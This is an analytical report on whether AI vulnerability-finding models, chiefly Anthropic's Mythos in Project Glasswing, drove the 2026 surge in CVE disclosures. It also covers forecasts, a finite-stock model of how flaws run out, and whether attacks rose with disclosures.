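Counting the CVEs that name Anthropic as the finder gives a much lower figure for its contribution. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which Garrity wrote in November, reports 442 such CVEs in seven months. That is about 63 a month and about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs that all organisations had published in 2026. Garrity searched CVE records, GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's own public list, and checked other advisories by hand.

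Set against the excess for the 21 organisations in June, the monthly average gives

$$\frac{63}{1{,}060} \approx 6\%$$

This division overstates Mythos's share in some ways. The 63 include CVEs of every severity, from all organisations, and flaws that other Claude models found, whereas the excess includes only serious CVEs from the 21 organisations. Of the 95 CVEs that Anthropic names on its dashboard, only eight were in those organisations' products. If the proportion is the same in Garrity's larger list, about five of the 63 belong to the 21, which would be 0.5% of the excess. June may also have differed from an average month, but even if all 442 had been published in June, they would make up only 42% of the excess.

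Garrity's count greatly underestimates how much Mythos found, because it mostly covers Anthropic's own reports to other people. When a vendor's engineer runs the model on the vendor's own code, the CVE usually credits the engineer or the vendor, if it credits anyone. Mozilla's 271 bugs are the clearest example. Partners could have used Mythos to find most of June's excess without changing the count.

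His count is roughly the part of Anthropic's contribution that an outsider can check one CVE at a time, which is a few hundred flaws over seven months. Any larger estimate has to rely on partners' statements, most of which give no numbers, or on comparing vendors' totals before and after they got the model.

### How many organisations sped up

Empirical Security tried a comparison over time, using a separate statistical model for each of the 100 CNAs that publish the most CVEs. The model looks for a month in which a CNA's growth rate changed. In a common form, it is

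$$\log \mu_t = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

where $\mu_t$ is the expected number of CVEs in month $t$, $b$ is the growth rate at first and $c$ is the change in that rate after month $\tau$. A CNA whose count has grown by 3% every month for years has not sped up by this definition, however many CVEs it now publishes. Adding a change of rate always makes the model fit a little better, so Empirical Security chose between versions with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which penalises extra parameters.

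The 24 CNAs that sped up did so in the 18 months before the study. Empirical Security published it in June, so roughly 15 of those months came before the Mythos announcement. A CNA that sped up in late 2025, as GitHub seems to have done, counts among the 24 even though Mythos can't have been the cause. For the register as a whole, the change the study reports came in October 2022.

The finding that 76 CNAs showed no acceleration is weaker evidence against an AI effect than it sounds. The study gives every CNA equal weight, so a few very large vendors could produce most of the rise while most CNAs stayed flat. The study is also better at detecting changes at large CNAs than at small ones. Under its statistical assumptions, a count of 400 a month normally varies by about 20 (the square root of 400), so a jump to 600 is unmistakable. A count of four a month normally varies by two, so a rise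 to six could easily be chance.

Its objection to adding up a chosen set of CNAs is stronger here than it was against Epoch AI's arithmetic. If Mythos caused the rise, disclosures should have sped up more at vendors with access than at vendors without it, and a single total for 21 organisations can't show whether they did.

### Partners against non-partners

The public evidence about who had early access divides the 21 roughly like this:

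| Evidence of early access | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Launch partner | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, VMware (through Broadcom) |
| Some other link to the programme | Apache, GitHub, Linux, Mozilla, Oracle |
| No link in Anthropic's announcements from April to June | Adobe, AMD, IBM, Intel, OpenSSL, Qualcomm, Red Hat, Samsung, SAP |

The links in the middle row vary in strength. Mozilla used the model, the Linux Foundation was a launch partner and Microsoft owns GitHub. Garrity calls Apache a participant, but his evidence is a donation from Anthropic. In its May update, Anthropic praises Oracle for fixing vulnerabilities faster but doesn't call it a partner. Some organisations in the last row may also have had access, since Anthropic's announcement doesn't name the 40 or more that joined alongside the launch partners.

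With monthly counts for each vendor, a researcher could measure how much more the partners grew:

$$\text{Relative growth} = \frac{\text{partners after} \div \text{partners before}}{\text{others after} \div \text{others before}}$$

If partners' counts quadrupled and the others' doubled, the estimated effect of access would be a factor of two. The shared doubling would reflect public models, outside researchers and general alarm. The calculation should use each vendor's own growth rate, because Chrome would dominate a pooled total for the partners. Counts of fixed bugs would be better than counts of CVEs, because Mozilla groups multiple bugs under one CVE and Google seems to have changed which flaws get CVEs.

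The few available figures are mixed. Garrity found that by May, disclosures had grown by 563% at Chrome and 181% at VMware, both on the partner side. But Adobe, which has no known link, published about 2.3 times as many CVEs in its June release as in an average month from January to May, while Microsoft published only about 1.5 times as many. Garrity also found rises of 132% at the hardware maker HPE and 114% at the network company F5, neither of which was a launch partner or is one of the 21. If those vendors had no access, much of the growth, at least outside Chrome, happened without it.

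Even a careful comparison of partners with other organisations would have problems. Anthropic chose partners that maintain critical software, and several already had large security teams and AI tools, so their disclosures might have grown faster anyway. Checking whether disclosures grew at the same rate in both groups during 2025 would help address this. Some of the benefit also reached organisations outside the programme, because partners could scan open-source code that other people maintain. Partners also got free credits and shared tools along with the model, so the comparison would measure the effect of the whole programme. Isolating the model's effect would take a different experiment, in which Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 get the same code and budget, and reviewers check the findings without knowing which model produced them.

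### The June suspension and the publication lag

An interruption in access might have provided another test. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

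This seems to have interrupted very little for most partners. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to only a small number of Glasswing partners on 9 June, so those partners lost a model they had been using for three days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that access to all its other models would continue, which would include Mythos Preview. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* relays a Bloomberg report that several companies still had an older preview version, though only Cisco, one of the 21, and the security firm Dragos officially confirmed that they did. Bloomberg also reported that some participants lost access, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which is not in Epoch AI's headline count.

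A longer interruption would have been hard to see in CVE counts anyway, because vendors take time to fix and publish what they find. Suppose a vendor finds 100 flaws a month, then gets a better model in April and starts finding 300 a month. It publishes 20% of each month's flaws that same month, 30% one month later, 30% two months later and 20% three months later.

| Month | Flaws found | CVEs published |
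|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 100 |
| April | 300 | 140 |
| May | 300 | 200 |
| June | 300 | 260 |
| July | 300 | 300 |

The vendor's published count would rise by 40% from March to April, although the vendor was finding three times as many flaws. If the vendor then lost access for part of June and found only 200 flaws that month, the drop in its published count would be spread from June to September and would be no more than 10% in any month. Ordinary variation in release dates would hide a drop that small.

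The lag also makes the comparison between partners and non-partners unreliable. In the example, the full effect of the new model doesn't appear until July. But on 2 June Anthropic announced that it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, many of them software vendors, without naming them. By the time the first partners' discoveries appeared in the register, some vendors in the comparison group may have been using Mythos too.

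## What happened after June, and whether the rise can last

In the August version of its figures, Epoch AI counted around 2,500 High and Critical CVEs from the 21 notable organizations in July. This broke June's record of around 1,550 and was about five times the pre-Mythos record of roughly 490. Disclosures across the register as a whole kept rising until October and then levelled off. How long they stay at that level depends on how many flaws remain undiscovered in older code and how quickly new code adds more. The counts so far are consistent with several possibilities.

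### The register from July to November

The August update gives no total for the 21 CNAs beyond July, but the 5 December version of Epoch AI's table covers all CNAs through the end of November.

| Month (2026) | Critical | High | Critical and High | Medium | No score | All CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 928 | 3,197 | 4,125 | 3,110 | 273 | 7,815 |
| July | 1,313 | 4,108 | 5,421 | 3,557 | 392 | 9,756 |
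| August | 1,814 | 5,231 | 7,045 | 4,110 | 691 | 12,252 |
| September | 1,557 | 6,191 | 7,748 | 5,251 | 1,360 | 14,922 |
| October | 1,609 | 6,883 | 8,492 | 6,973 | 866 | 17,001 |
| November | 1,439 | 6,556 | 7,995 | 6,949 | 1,493 | 17,223 |

The register listed 8,492 serious CVEs in October, 2.9 times its pre-announcement record of 2,926, set in March. June's total had been only 1.4 times that record. By October the rise had probably spread beyond the 21. Subtracting their July total from the register's leaves about 2,920 serious CVEs from everyone else. If everyone else had published the same number in October, the 21 would have had to publish about 5,570, more than twice their July total.

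November had 6% fewer serious CVEs than October, but this is poor evidence of a decline because November is a day shorter and more of its CVEs still had no score on 5 December. If unscored CVEs turn out to be serious as often as scored ones from the same month, there were about 289 serious CVEs per day in October and 292 in November.

The mix of severities changed more. Between August and November, Critical CVEs fell by 21% and Medium ones rose by 69%, so the share of scored CVEs that were serious dropped from 61% to 51%. Vendors may have fixed the worst flaws first and reached the Medium ones later. Searchers may also be running out of Critical flaws to find, or the organisations now joining the surge may have less dangerous flaws to report.

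### Microsoft's releases and Chrome's

Microsoft's July release was its largest up to then. Krebs on Security (2026) counted at least 570 fixes, while The Next Web's *Microsoft’s record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs* gives Microsoft's own count as 622. The difference may lie in fixes that Microsoft ships outside the monthly batch. Paganini (2026), in *Microsoft’s Biggest Patch Tuesday*, mentions 204 of those in early September, in Azure, Edge and other services. Brian Krebs wrote under his article that he generally leaves out Chromium bugs, which some publications include, but that can't explain the gap if The Next Web is right that there were 428 Chromium bugs on top of the 622.

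Reports of the August release disagree by far more. Cyber Security News (2026) counted 394 fixes and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Shatters Patch Tuesday Record With 974 CVE Fixes in September 2026* (2026) gives 400, but The Next Web's *Microsoft patches a record 974 flaws, and two are already under attack* gives about 620. The higher figure is probably wrong. The same article cites Ars Technica's count of 2,760 Microsoft fixes from January to September. If August had 620, the published figures for March to September would add up to 2,727, leaving only 33 for January and February combined. An August count of 400 would leave 253, which is much more plausible. The 620 may be July's count of 622, assigned to the wrong month.

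Microsoft's releases shrank by about 30% in August and then more than doubled in September. Microsoft's notes for September list 974 of its own CVEs. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports, counted 972 new ones, or 997 including those in Chromium. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 723 of the flaws were in Windows and 111 in Office.

The number of fixes in Chrome releases fell instead. Chrome 149 had 429 in early June. A release in late July had 370, according to SecurityWeek, and Google lists 327 for Chrome 152 in August, 24% fewer than in Chrome 149. These lists also lag behind the discovery of flaws. Chrome 152 fixed one critical flaw that an outside researcher had reported on 27 March and another that Google had found on 25 May.

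### 100,000 CVEs, and the forecasts

The year's total passed 100,000 in mid-November, although trackers differ on the day. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of 100,222 on the afternoon of 13 November and CVE.ICU's count of 97,664 the next morning. Since the later count is lower, the two must differ in what they include, probably because they treat withdrawn records differently or file some records under different dates. Epoch AI's table stood at 88,834 at the end of October and, at November's average of 574 a day, would have reached 100,000 around the 20th.

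Trackers' totals also differ for completed years. For 2025, Epoch AI's monthly figures add up to 47,801, CVE.ICU lists 48,150, and Computer Weekly reports that FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, observed 49,972. These differences are small compared with a doubling.

In February, FIRST (2026) predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for 2026, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. In June it raised its forecast to about 66,000 (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The register's count for 2026 passed both forecasts in September.

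FIRST's February forecast interval was more accurate than its median. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) quotes FIRST as calling a total of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible". But Epoch AI's table already had 109,348 CVEs for the year on 5 December, and at November's rate the total will pass the February interval's upper bound around 20 December. FIRST also expected fewer CVEs in 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median forecast of 51,018 for 2027, which three months at November's rate would exceed.

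The February model learned from past publication, and nothing in that record resembled what was about to happen. The June revision is harder to excuse, because by then the register was already rising. Jerry Gamblin, a co-author of the forecast, described the calculation in May under the name jgamblin. He used exponential smoothing, which in its simplest form updates an estimated level $\ell_t$ from each new count $x_t$:

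$$\ell_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to recent counts. The forecast extends the estimated level forward, along with any trend and seasonal pattern. Gamblin's data ended on 30 April, and he warned that the forecast depended on current publishing practices continuing. He forecast 5,498 CVEs for June and 5,593 for November. The actual November count was 3.1 times the forecast.

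Gamblin also reasonably expected the early growth to slow, because part of it came from a backlog of old advisories that would eventually run out. From January to April, GitHub published 4,313 CVEs for open-source projects, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was giving CVE numbers to those advisories. VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that no other CNA has claimed, published 837, up from 26. Gamblin expected AI-assisted searching to matter more in the second half of the year, but his projection did not account for it.

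In reporting the revision, Salivio repeats FIRST's misleading statement that CVEs through April were 46.3% above the earlier projection. Gamblin's page shows that this figure is based on a forecast of 43,757 for the year, but FIRST's published median was 59,427. A third of that median is 19,809, and the actual four-month count was 20,293, about 2% more. Measured against its median, FIRST's February forecast was still on course at the end of April and failed afterwards.

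### A simple model of a finite stock

A model of the supply of flaws can show, at least roughly, when that supply will run out, which forecasts that extend a past trend can't do.

Suppose a body of code contains 10,000 hidden flaws, and searchers find each remaining one with a probability of 1% a month. They find about 100 in the first month. Now suppose a better tool raises the probability to 5%. Finds jump to 500, but each month's search leaves fewer flaws for the next. With $N$ flaws at the start and a monthly probability $p$, the expected number found in month $t$ is

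$$F_t = pN(1-p)^{t-1}$$

For $N = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.05$, this gives about 284 discoveries in month 12 and 154 in month 24, by which time searchers have found about 7,100 of the original 10,000 vulnerabilities. Monthly discoveries therefore spike and then decline over a long period, even if the tool keeps working equally well.

Real code keeps changing, and the changes bring in new flaws. If $a$ new flaws enter each month, the hidden stock $S_t$ follows

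$$S_{t+1} = S_t - pS_t + a$$

The stock stops changing when finds equal arrivals, $pS = a$. So the long-run number of finds is $a$, whatever the value of $p$. Until then, finds approach that level at a rate set by $p$:

$$F_t = a + (F_1 - a)(1-p)^{t-1}$$

| Finds per month, starting from 10,000 flaws with p = 5% | No new flaws | 100 new flaws a month | 300 new flaws a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
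| Month 12 | 284 | 328 | 414 |
| Month 24 | 154 | 223 | 361 |
| Long run | 0 | 100 | 300 |

In the case with 100 new flaws a month, 100 flaws were also found each month before the better tool arrived, and finds eventually return to that rate. The better tool still does lasting good that the monthly count doesn't show. The stock of hidden flaws falls from 10,000 to 2,000, and the average flaw stays hidden for 20 months instead of 100.

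### How better models change both numbers

AI keeps changing the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose that after a year at 5%, a new model raises the monthly probability to 10%. If no new flaws have entered, about 5,400 of the original 10,000 remain, so monthly finds jump from 284 to about 540, higher than the first peak. If models improve often enough, monthly finds can stay flat or keep rising even as fewer flaws remain. Starting from 10,000 flaws, searchers with steadily improving tools could find exactly 500 a month for 20 months, until none were left.

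Some flaws are also easier to find than others. If 1,000 of the 10,000 each had a 30% chance of being found each month, and the other 9,000 had a 1% chance, discoveries would start at 390 a month and fall to 87 by month 12, with about 8,000 flaws remaining. A steep fall could therefore mean that one generation of tools has found most of the easy flaws. A later model might make the remaining flaws easy to find and start another surge.

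AI also affects how many flaws enter the code. If it lets developers write much more code with the same density of mistakes, $a$ rises in proportion, but if it checks changes before release, $a$ falls. Even without AI, the amount of code changed is only loosely related to the number of flaws introduced. In *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the two across releases, though they had only eight releases to compare.

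### The older dispute over whether flaws run out

Long before AI was used to find flaws, people disagreed about whether finding them uses up the supply. Rescorla (2005) argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that the data did not clearly show that searching for flaws improved software. The fuller workshop version uses a continuous form of the same finite-stock model. Rescorla counted the flaws reported in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 as each release aged, and found no statistically significant decline in any of them. He also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and found a clear decline only for those from 1999.

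When he pooled all 1,391 flaws, which he says exaggerates depletion, the fitted curve fell by about 2% a month. At that rate, the stock would take almost three years to halve. The data were also consistent with no depletion.

Rescorla cared about this because publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. If $C_{pub}$ is the cost of attacks after publication, $C_{priv}$ is the extra cost when attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, and $p_r$ is the chance that they would find it, publication reduces the cost of attacks only if

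$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If the supply of flaws is practically endless, attackers are very unlikely to find any particular one, so $p_r$ is close to zero and leaving a flaw undisclosed does less harm than disclosing it. AI weakens this argument, because staying silent is much riskier if attackers have similar tools. For example, raising the monthly chance of discovery from 1% to 5% raises the chance that a given flaw is found within a year from 11% to 46%.

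In 2006, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla with more accurate dates for when flaws were introduced. He had relied on a database that often listed only recent versions as affected, which makes flaws look younger than they are. Ozment and Schechter traced each OpenBSD flaw through the project's code history to the release that introduced it, then followed the flaws already present in version 2.3, from May 1998, for seven and a half years. Reports of these flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) don't overlap. Half of the reported flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found.

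Despite the dispute, the two results are fairly close. The fall from 58 to 28 between halves in the OpenBSD data is a decline of roughly 1.6% a month, near Rescorla's pooled estimate of 2%. This comparison is rough because a simple exponential curve didn't fit the OpenBSD data. Both results are consistent with slow depletion, which would be hard to see in a few months of data.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD series to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They concluded that both programs had become more secure, but that current developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. In the model's terms, the stock of old vulnerabilities was shrinking, but the inflow of new ones wasn't clearly falling.

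None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking for flaws. Rescorla's only indicator of effort was the number of flaws found, which was also what he was trying to explain. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A decline in reports can mean that fewer people are looking.

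Another limit of such studies is that they can estimate how many flaws remain for the tools of their day to find, but not how many a new kind of tool will find. Ozment and Schechter estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the flaws in OpenBSD 2.3 by the end of 2005. But the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Anthropic described when it announced Mythos Preview must have been in the code for most of their study without anyone reporting it. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from nine years, about 15 a month, whereas Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 alone.

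### What Mozilla, Google and Microsoft expect

Mozilla is the most optimistic of the three. *The zero-days are numbered*, which it published in April with Firefox 150, says that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla had found no kind of flaw that people can discover but the model can't. It also argues that Firefox is modular and built for people to understand, so better models shouldn't reveal entirely new kinds of vulnerability.

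That is a good reason to expect a limited stock of bugs in any one version of Firefox, but clearing it can still take years. The bigger problem, which Mozilla raises in a footnote, is that bugs could grow in complexity faster than tools improve at finding them if AI-written code becomes too complex for people to understand.

Google attributes Chrome's higher counts to better detection rather than worse code, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google is also trying to reduce the number of new flaws with automated checks, which stopped more than 20 in May, one of them critical. These checks run on all code changes every 24 hours, according to Security Affairs' *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*.

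That number would help predict the size of future Chrome releases if Google also disclosed what share of new flaws the checks catch. If they catch half, about 20 a month get through, and releases should eventually shrink to a small fraction of Chrome 152's 327 fixes. If they catch a tenth, about 180 a month get through, and releases will stay large. The decline since June is consistent with either case.

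In May, Microsoft expected its releases to keep growing "for some time" and wrote of larger ones becoming the norm. It also reported that AI was finding more flaws, mostly of well-understood kinds, in code its staff had already studied closely. This suggests that AI is uncovering a backlog of old flaws, though Microsoft gives no figures for their age.

In September, the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that the counts would keep rising as AI improved, then fall as it ran out of flaws to find (*Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, 2026). He said it was unknown how high the counts would peak or when they would fall.

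### Why the counts to November can't settle it

The simplest version of the model doesn't fit the 2026 data. After a single jump in the chance of discovery, discoveries should fall from the start, but the count in the register rose for six months in a row after April. More searchers, newer models and the delay between finding and publishing could all have raised the count while the stock of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. A high inflow of new flaws could also have raised it.

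A levelling-off is also hard to interpret, because the number of flaws published each month can hold steady while discovery declines. Suppose vendors can fix and publish only 300 flaws a month. In the example with 10,000 flaws, where each has a 5% chance of being found each month and no new ones are added, discoveries fall from 500 in the first month to 154 in month 24. Vendors would still publish 300 a month for almost two years because of the backlog.

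The register also combines products at different stages. Google was searching the wider Chrome codebase early in the year, and Chrome's releases were shrinking by August, while Microsoft's largest release came in September. Even if disclosures for every product spike and then decline, the total can stay high as long as new organisations keep starting their own searches.

The age of the flaws would be a better guide than their number to whether the rise can last. In the model, if searchers find 5% of the remaining flaws each month, the average flaw is 20 months old when found, once discoveries keep pace with new flaws. The average is much higher while searchers are still clearing an old stock. Ozment and Schechter's method of tracing each flaw to the release that introduced it would work today for open-source projects such as Firefox, Chromium and Linux. The count should eventually fall a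 long way if most of the autumn's CVEs trace back to code from before 2020, but the high level is more likely to last if a growing share comes from code written in the last year or two.

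## Whether attacks rose with disclosures

Attackers exploited more newly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 than in 2025, but not a larger share of them. Google counted about two thirds more exploited vulnerabilities per month in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025, while disclosures across the whole register rose by about four fifths. Other trackers show a smaller rise in attacks.

### Disclosed, exploitable and exploited

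A disclosed flaw is exploitable if someone can write an exploit that works on the software as people run it. Nobody knows how many CVEs are exploitable, because nobody tries to write an exploit for each one, and success depends on who is trying. A flaw is counted as exploited only when someone finds and reports evidence of an attack.

These three totals can change independently. A better search tool raises the number of disclosed flaws. A model that is better at writing exploits raises the number of exploitable flaws, even in a month with no new CVEs. The number of known attacks also depends on what attackers want and whether victims notice.

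Several organisations keep lists of exploited flaws. CISA runs the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which covers flaws with confirmed attacks. VulnCheck keeps a longer list that draws on outside reports and on its own "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it watches for attacks. Google's threat analysts keep a third count. The totals for 2025 differ by a factor of seven:

| Count | Total for 2025 | What it includes |
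|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 | Flaws disclosed and exploited in 2025 |
| CISA | 245 | Flaws added to its list in 2025, whatever their age |
| VulnCheck, 2025 CVEs only | 422 | CVEs published in 2025 with evidence of an attack |
| VulnCheck, all | 884 | Flaws of any age with the first evidence of an attack in 2025 |

The CISA figure comes from the security company Black Kite, the 422 from CyberScoop, and the 884 from *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026).

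Every list of exploited flaws misses some. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers used 61 flaws against VulnCheck's canaries, which are decoy machines, in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had listed only 12 of them. Decoys also miss flaws that are on the lists. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation data, the internet-facing decoys it follows have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the listed flaws, including 45% of those in network devices, 2% of those in operating systems and none of those in Apple products. Decoys don't record attacks aimed at a single target, such as a journalist's phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise warns that its zero-day figures for 2025 may not reflect all zero-day attacks.

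### Google's study of 30 September

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares disclosures with attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. It counts 141 distinct vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports this as a rise from 10.5 to 18 a month, which a subheading calls "almost 100%". Google's totals average 10.6 and 17.6 a month, a rise of 67%.

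A rise that large is very unlikely to be chance. The two periods cover 20 months and 268 exploited flaws. If the pace had not changed, about 107 of those flaws, give or take 8, would have fallen in the eight months of 2026, but 141 did. However, Google's average for 2026 combines months before and after the Mythos announcement, so it can't show when the rise began.

Google attributes the rise to fast, targeted use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", as quoted by Greig (2026) in *Google*. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the study, told Greig that a flaw is high-risk if an attack would do notable, direct harm without facing a major obstacle. Analysts also expect such attacks to be reliable and to work on a wide scale. Google uses its own rating, which differs from CVSS.

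Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that attackers exploited 28 high-risk flaws in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. Subtracting these from the totals gives a striking result:

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All others | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Total | 10.6 | 17.6 |

The whole increase came from high-risk flaws. Analysts may raise a flaw's rating once attacks on it begin, which could explain some of the increase but probably not a fourfold rise.

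The point about zero-days is less well supported, because they account for a good part of the rise. Google's monthly average for zero-days rose from 8 to 11, which is about three of the seven extra exploited flaws a month. The rest are n-days, which attackers used after a patch or public description existed. N-days grew much faster, from under three a month to between six and seven.

The study also found a change in the kinds of flaws disclosed. High-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, though they were still only about 3% of the total. Google attributes the rise to a wider range of affected vendors and vendors that publish in large batches. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably found let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others.

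| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The remainder must include all the high-risk flaws, so the group that produced the increase in attacks makes up no larger a share of AI's finds than of other people's. The data therefore don't fully support Markovic's headline that AI finds the flaws attackers want. Google also thinks the share of medium-risk flaws is larger mostly because researchers often point their AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between privilege levels. Google can identify only some of the flaws that AI found.

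### The exploited share

Epoch AI's table for all CNAs supplies a denominator for Google's counts. It has 47,801 CVEs for 2025 and 56,911 for January to August 2026, which gives

$$\frac{127}{47{,}801} \approx 0.27\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{141}{56{,}911} \approx 0.25\%$$

Both are roughly one in 400, and the difference between them is well within chance. (Google's own figure for 2026 is 0.23%, or one in 431, because it counts more disclosures than Epoch AI does.)

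The exploited share for 2026 is probably a bit too low, because 39% of the CVEs in the eight-month total came out in July and August, and attackers had at most two months to use those before the study's data ended. In 2025, only 18% of the year's CVEs came out in the last two months. Some of the July and August CVEs will have been exploited since.

The share is also a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by CVEs, because the CVE Program has let more organisations issue numbers, which raises the count of CVEs without giving attackers anything new. If a vendor started numbering its minor bugs, the exploited share would fall but nobody would be safer. For someone defending a network, the rise from 10.6 to 17.6 exploited flaws a month matters more than a flat share.

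### VulnCheck's 1.4% and other counts

VulnCheck puts the exploited share at 1.4% for the first half of 2026, more than five times the share from Google's data. It divided the 495 flaws whose first known attack came in that period by the number of CVEs published in the same period. The exploited flaws did not have to be among those CVEs. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year, including 55 for more than four years.

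Older CVEs explain part of the gap in 2025. Counting only CVEs published that year cuts VulnCheck's total by a factor of 2.1, from 884 to 422. That is still 3.3 times Google's 127, so VulnCheck must also be counting attacks that Google doesn't see or doesn't accept. Content management systems, the software behind many websites, account for a third of VulnCheck's exploited flaws for the half-year, and many of those are in WordPress plugins. Patchstack, which specialises in these plugins, was the first to report 70 of the 495, more than any other source, while CISA was the first to report 19.

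The 1.4% is steady only over the last few months. VulnCheck's ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), was 1.9% in the first half of 2025. It fell because CVEs multiplied faster than attacks. Other trackers show the same pattern:

| Exploitation count | Periods compared | Growth in disclosures | Growth in exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
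| Google | 2025 and January to August 2026, per month | 79% (Epoch AI's totals) | 67% |
| CISA's list | Year on year, to October 2026 | 105% | 37% |
| VulnCheck | Second half of 2025 and first half of 2026 | 45% | 10% |
| Rapid7, High and Critical only | Second and third quarters of 2026 | 104% (Epoch AI's totals) | 8% |

The CISA row comes from an analysis by Cisco's research unit Talos, described in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). The last row combines two reports from the security company Rapid7. Rapid7 counted 40 newly exploited High and Critical flaws in the second quarter, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 43 for the third.

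Rapid7's figures are the most useful for the period after the Mythos announcement, because both quarters fall almost entirely within it. Between those quarters, the number of serious CVEs in the register doubled, while the number of newly exploited ones barely changed. Exploitation had risen more before Mythos Preview existed as a product. Rapid7 (2026) reports that the number of exploited High and Critical flaws rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025, which is about 37 a quarter. Christiaan Beek, who heads Rapid7's intelligence work, said in October that company boards often confuse the explosion in AI discovery of flaws with a rise in exploitation "which hasn't materialized".

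Cornelißen, relaying a report in The Register, gives 1,363 exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for 2026 by 13 November. Cornelißen does not explain the figure, but it seems more likely to count something broader than the 495 from mid-year, such as every entry VulnCheck added this year. If the two figures do count the same thing, VulnCheck added 868 flaws in four and a half months and its monthly pace more than doubled, which would be the clearest sign so far of attacks following disclosures. But Zero Day Clock, which merges several catalogues including VulnCheck's, had only 674 listings for the first eight months of the year, about 84 a month compared with 71 in 2025. Most of the increase would therefore have to fall within ten weeks of autumn.

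Late evidence could still change all of these comparisons. Garrity's fairest test accounts for this by giving each group of CVEs the same 31 days from publication. About 200 CVEs published in the first half of 2026 had a known attack within that time, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. By that measure, attacks had barely increased by June, though the largest batches of CVEs had not yet been published.

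### From patch to exploit

A patch protects the people who install it, but it also shows everyone else where the flaw was. If a patch adds a length check to stop a buffer overflow, anyone can find the missing check by comparing the old program with the new one. The CVE record narrows the search further by naming the product, the affected versions and the type of mistake. Machines without the patch still have the flaw, which is now much easier to find.

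This comparison used to take a specialist's time. Google's analysts think attackers may now be using AI to study patches, announcements and sample exploits, and that this may be why n-day attacks grew faster than zero-days, but they have not measured it. Their explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview's clearest lead over other models was in writing exploits for known flaws.

Attacks also seem to be starting sooner. VulnCheck found that the median time from publication to the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. For the serious flaws that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter, the average was three days.

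Patches reveal a lot about the flaws they fix, yet thousands more patches didn't lead to thousands more attacks, probably because attackers already had enough flaws to choose from. Of Rapid7's 43 exploited flaws, 34 needed neither a login nor any action by a user, which suits an attacker who wants to break into many machines at once. Attackers can do a lot with a few flaws of that kind, and most CVEs are nothing like them.

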